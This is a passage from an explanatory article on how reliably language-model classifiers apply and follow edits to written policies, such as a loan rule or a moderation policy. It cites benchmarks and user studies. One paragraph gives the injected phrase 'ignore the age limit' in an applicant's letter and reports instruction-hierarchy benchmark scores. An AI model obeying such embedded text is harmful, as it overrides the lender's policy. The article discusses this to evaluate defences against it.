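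| "Good income" means | B (27, earns 55k) | D (29, earns 45k) | F (30, earns 52k) | H (34, earns 65k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40k | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Over 50k | approve | refuse | approve | approve |
| Over 60k | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Over 70k | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

In the rule list, changing 30 to 26 altered the decisions for B and F only. With a plain-language policy, the same edit could also get D approved. It could change the decision for H, who is 34, because the model rereads the policy and may apply a different income cutoff. The model might also vary the cutoff with age, since 55k is a better income at 27 than at 50.

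The lender can avoid this problem by writing "over 50k", but many policies contain terms that no number can replace. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When two models reached different decisions, they tended to cite different rules from the same policy. Reviewers who judged which decision was better had an agreement score of only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of these cases may have no single right answer.

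Defining the term may not help much either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how models handle slurs that the targeted community has reclaimed, and found that explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

### Labels, keyword rules and prompts compared

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways for people to build their own filter. (This is a different Wang from the one behind GAM Changer.) The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. They imagined that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to remove unwanted comments on videos about gun control. Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" for the final test, then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems:

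- a classifier that learned from comments they labelled
- an editor for keyword rules, such as "remove comments that contain one of these insults and one of these party names"
- a prompt in ordinary English, which GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) applied to each comment

The three kinds of filter did not differ significantly in accuracy. The prompts caught more of the unwanted comments, and recall was 23 points higher than with the rules and 21 points higher than with the labels. F1 was higher by 10.5 and 14.1 points, respectively. But participants wanted to remove only about 35 of the 100 test comments, so the 23-point gain over the rules is about eight comments. Since accuracy was about the same, the prompts must also have removed roughly eight more comments that people wanted to keep.

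Prompts were also the fastest, reaching 95 per cent of their best F1 within five minutes on average, but they improved little after that. The rules started lower and kept catching more unwanted comments for the full 15 minutes.

When people built a filter by labelling comments, they refined it by labelling more, but could not tell which label had caused a mistake. The rule editor highlighted the phrase that had triggered a removal, so people could add a missing spelling or synonym, although keywords could not account for context. When prompting GPT-4, people reworded their descriptions, pasted in examples, or wrote lists of forbidden words that looked much like rules. GPT-4 sometimes kept a comment that a participant had pasted in as an example of what to remove. It also removed "Jessica is the best", and the participant could only guess why.

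Participants had no clear favourite overall. One preferred rules "because I know what's going into them", even though she thought prompts were better at catching things.

Edits to the prompt system were more predictable because Wang and colleagues sent each of a user's prompts to GPT-4 separately and, after an edit, resubmitted only the prompt that had changed. An edit to the prompt about insults, for example, could not change what the prompt about violence removed. This restores part of the limit that formal rules place on an edit's effects, though the edited prompt can still produce unexpected results.

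### A classifier that reads its policy at run time

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download to classify text according to a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models interpret the developer's policy when they classify text, so the developer can change the classifier by editing the policy, without retraining.

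OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger model got 46.3 per cent of texts right and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking got 43.2 per cent, and its internal model Safety Reasoner got 52.2 per cent. On an older set of moderation examples with less strict scoring, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9 per cent.

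OpenAI states two main limits of the new models. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and the models need too much time and computing power to read everything on a large platform. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should examine.

A model's written reasoning can misstate the policy it actually applies. A lender that changes the age limit to 26 cannot confirm the change by reading the model's explanation of one decision, because the explanation might cite 26 while the decision follows something else, or the reverse.

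### How well do models follow written rules?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models a conversation and a policy, and asked which of its rules the conversation broke. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The table gives the June 2026 results, as the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of broken rules.

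| Model | Separate rules (about 16) | With exceptions and extra conditions (about 29) | The same structure with invented concepts (about 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

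These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual rules, because one mistake anywhere in the policy makes the whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, a model that judges each rule correctly 96.2 per cent of the time will get all 16 right in 54 per cent of cases, which is GPT-5.5's score. With 29 rules, the same model would get everything right in about 33 per cent of cases, close to GPT-5.5's score of 35.3 per cent. Policy length could therefore explain most of GPT-5.5's drop between the first two columns. It can't explain gpt-oss-safeguard's steep drop or the low scores with invented concepts.

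The benchmark's answers are not perfect either. Other language models chose them by majority vote, and experts agreed with just over 90 per cent of the answers they reviewed.

Exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models in the second column. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed the context that ruled it out. Asking about one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard a great deal, but the researchers had already gathered the exceptions for each question. A lender would have to gather them itself, much as someone editing a rule list has to check the rules above the one she changes.

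Models do better with simpler policies and yes-or-no answers. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on eligibility rules. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got all 43 cases right on a UK immigration requirement that applicants can meet in several ways. On an invented spacecraft regulation with exceptions to exceptions, GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right in March 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61. The researchers' company, Aethis, sells a rule engine that got every case right, which was guaranteed because the engine's own rules defined the correct answers.

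The results also changed without any edit. This is more worrying for an editor, because a lender that tests its written policy one month may be running a different classifier the next. In March, Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven cases it had failed, and it was wrong all 70 times. In April, with the same prompt and the same model name, it got 67 of the 68 cases right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct answers to 60.

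A model applying a written policy can also receive conflicting instructions, for example if an applicant's letter says "ignore the age limit". *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models follow the instruction with more authority. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.2 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.0 and GPT-5 Mini scored 86.4. The best models are now good at this, but the problem doesn't arise with a formal rule, because the letter isn't one of its inputs. This ability also doesn't help when two rules of equal authority in the same policy conflict, so the lender has to decide which one takes priority.

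### Does the model follow an edit?

The test closest to the loan example changed a number in a rule. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, edited a small classifier's written rules without retraining it. They used 30 cases whose correct answer changed with the edit and 30 whose correct answer stayed the same. For each case, the classifier gave separate answers on whether the case complied with the rule and whether it was safe.

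The first answer was right for all 30 unchanged cases but only 21 of the changed ones. One edit cut the time a company could keep data from 90 days to 30, but the classifier still called all six newly forbidden cases compliant. The second answer was right for all 30 changed cases, but it also called six legal 14-day periods unsafe. Someone who checked only one group of cases could have concluded from either answer that the edits worked perfectly.

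Hu and colleagues also split one category into two. The classifier was 83 per cent accurate overall but failed all four cases that needed the new distinction. The model had only two billion parameters, and larger ones are probably better at following such edits. *SingGuard* (2026) also warns that a new policy in the prompt may not change a model's judgement. Its remedy is to train the model on the same content under policies that require different answers, so that it learns to read the policy.

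Edits can also have large unintended effects on strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 had made seven mistakes, all wrongful refusals, and in March 2026 Simpson and colleagues tried to fix them by telling the model to consider each exemption separately. The new prompt cut the wrongful refusals to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent. The instruction was sensible and easy to read, but nobody could have predicted those 20 errors from its text.

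### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Rewording a rule should not change decisions if the meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. They changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each new version meant the same as the old one. The researchers also ran the original policy several times to see how often the verdict changed without any rewording, and tried a deliberately more lenient policy.

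| Model | Verdicts that differed between identical runs | Additional changes after rewording | Changes under a more lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four smaller models, with up to 9.1 per cent additional changes (DeepSeek-V3.2). Rewording affected GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, no more than a rerun did.

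In Weng and colleagues' tests, the models clearly do respond to the policy's content. In every model, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did, and almost all of the changes it caused were in the expected direction. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the models react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

Older models could be far more sensitive to wording. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), rewording the instruction cut the false-alarm rate of a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 97 to 49 per cent on one set of harmless requests. The rates of two other small models from that year changed by three points or less on the same test.

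Variation between identical runs is a bigger problem for finding the cases an edit affects. If a lender ran GPT-5.6-sol twice on 1,000 applicants and 6.3 per cent of the decisions differed, 63 applicants would appear to be affected even though nobody had edited the policy. If an edit really affected 20 people, they would be hard to pick out from the applicants whose decisions varied anyway. Ordinary applications would probably vary less, because half the cases in the main sample were deliberately ambiguous. Still, the lender should run each version of the policy several times and look for applicants whose usual decision has changed.

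### Translating a request into a formal rule

One compromise is to use the language model only to write the rule. The user describes a change in plain language, the model drafts a formal rule, and the user checks it before it takes effect. An ordinary program then applies the rule, so there is again a limit on which cases an edit can affect. The formal rule must also replace vague words with exact ones. If the loan officer asks for "a good income", the draft must contain a number, and she can see whether it is 50k or 60k before anyone gets a decision.

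Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, tested the drafting step with the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." A checker ran each draft on six cases that the model had not seen and returned any error message for another attempt. All five runs ended with a rule that passed, three of them at the first attempt. Across 12 policies, models repaired 14 of 15 faulty drafts within two attempts when the error message included the fix, compared with 8 of 15 when it did not.

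These rules were easy, and a draft can pass every test case and still be wrong. If the loan officer asks for "over 26" and the model writes "age ≥ 26", only applicants who are exactly 26 get the wrong decision. The mistake will go unnoticed unless a test case includes that age or the officer knows the difference between ">" and "≥".

Several systems try to help users notice when a formal rule doesn't match their request. *ABDA-NL* (2026) shows users the exact rule and uses a second call to the language model to flag any mismatch. *U-Define* (2026) recommends showing which phrase became which part of the rule, then translating the rule back into plain language for the user to confirm. Handschuh and colleagues call such a back-translation the main safeguard when a model turns a person's question into a formal query. The back-translation has to be precise, though, because a user could miss a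 mistake about an age limit if it said "applicants from 26" instead of "applicants aged 26 or older."

People seem to like checking translations. In *VeriPlan* (2025), all 12 participants said checking and adjusting the rules gave them a sense of control over the AI's plans. Without the rule translator, they rated the system lower on performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and five gave up after at most two attempts.

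*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who could read the database queries that a model wrote for them, but its data could not show whether they noticed when the model's translation was wrong in a way that wasn't obvious. The study lists this first among its questions for future research, and proposes giving users faulty queries and counting how many they catch. Another of its open questions is what would happen with people who can't read the queries at all, just as many end users can't read formal rules.

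Translation also requires the facts to exist as features. A program can compare an age with 26, but it can't tell whether a comment is a personal attack, which is why the keyword rules in Wang and colleagues' study missed so much. In such cases, a language model can extract the facts and formal rules can make the decision. Handschuh and colleagues tried this on 376 contract documents. When a model alone had to produce complete lists, such as every agreement that met some condition, it got none of six right at a low reasoning setting. When the model only extracted facts and rules compiled the answers, all ten answers were correct. With a much smaller model, however, their strict checks on the extracted facts rejected correct values, and accuracy fell to 45 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone.
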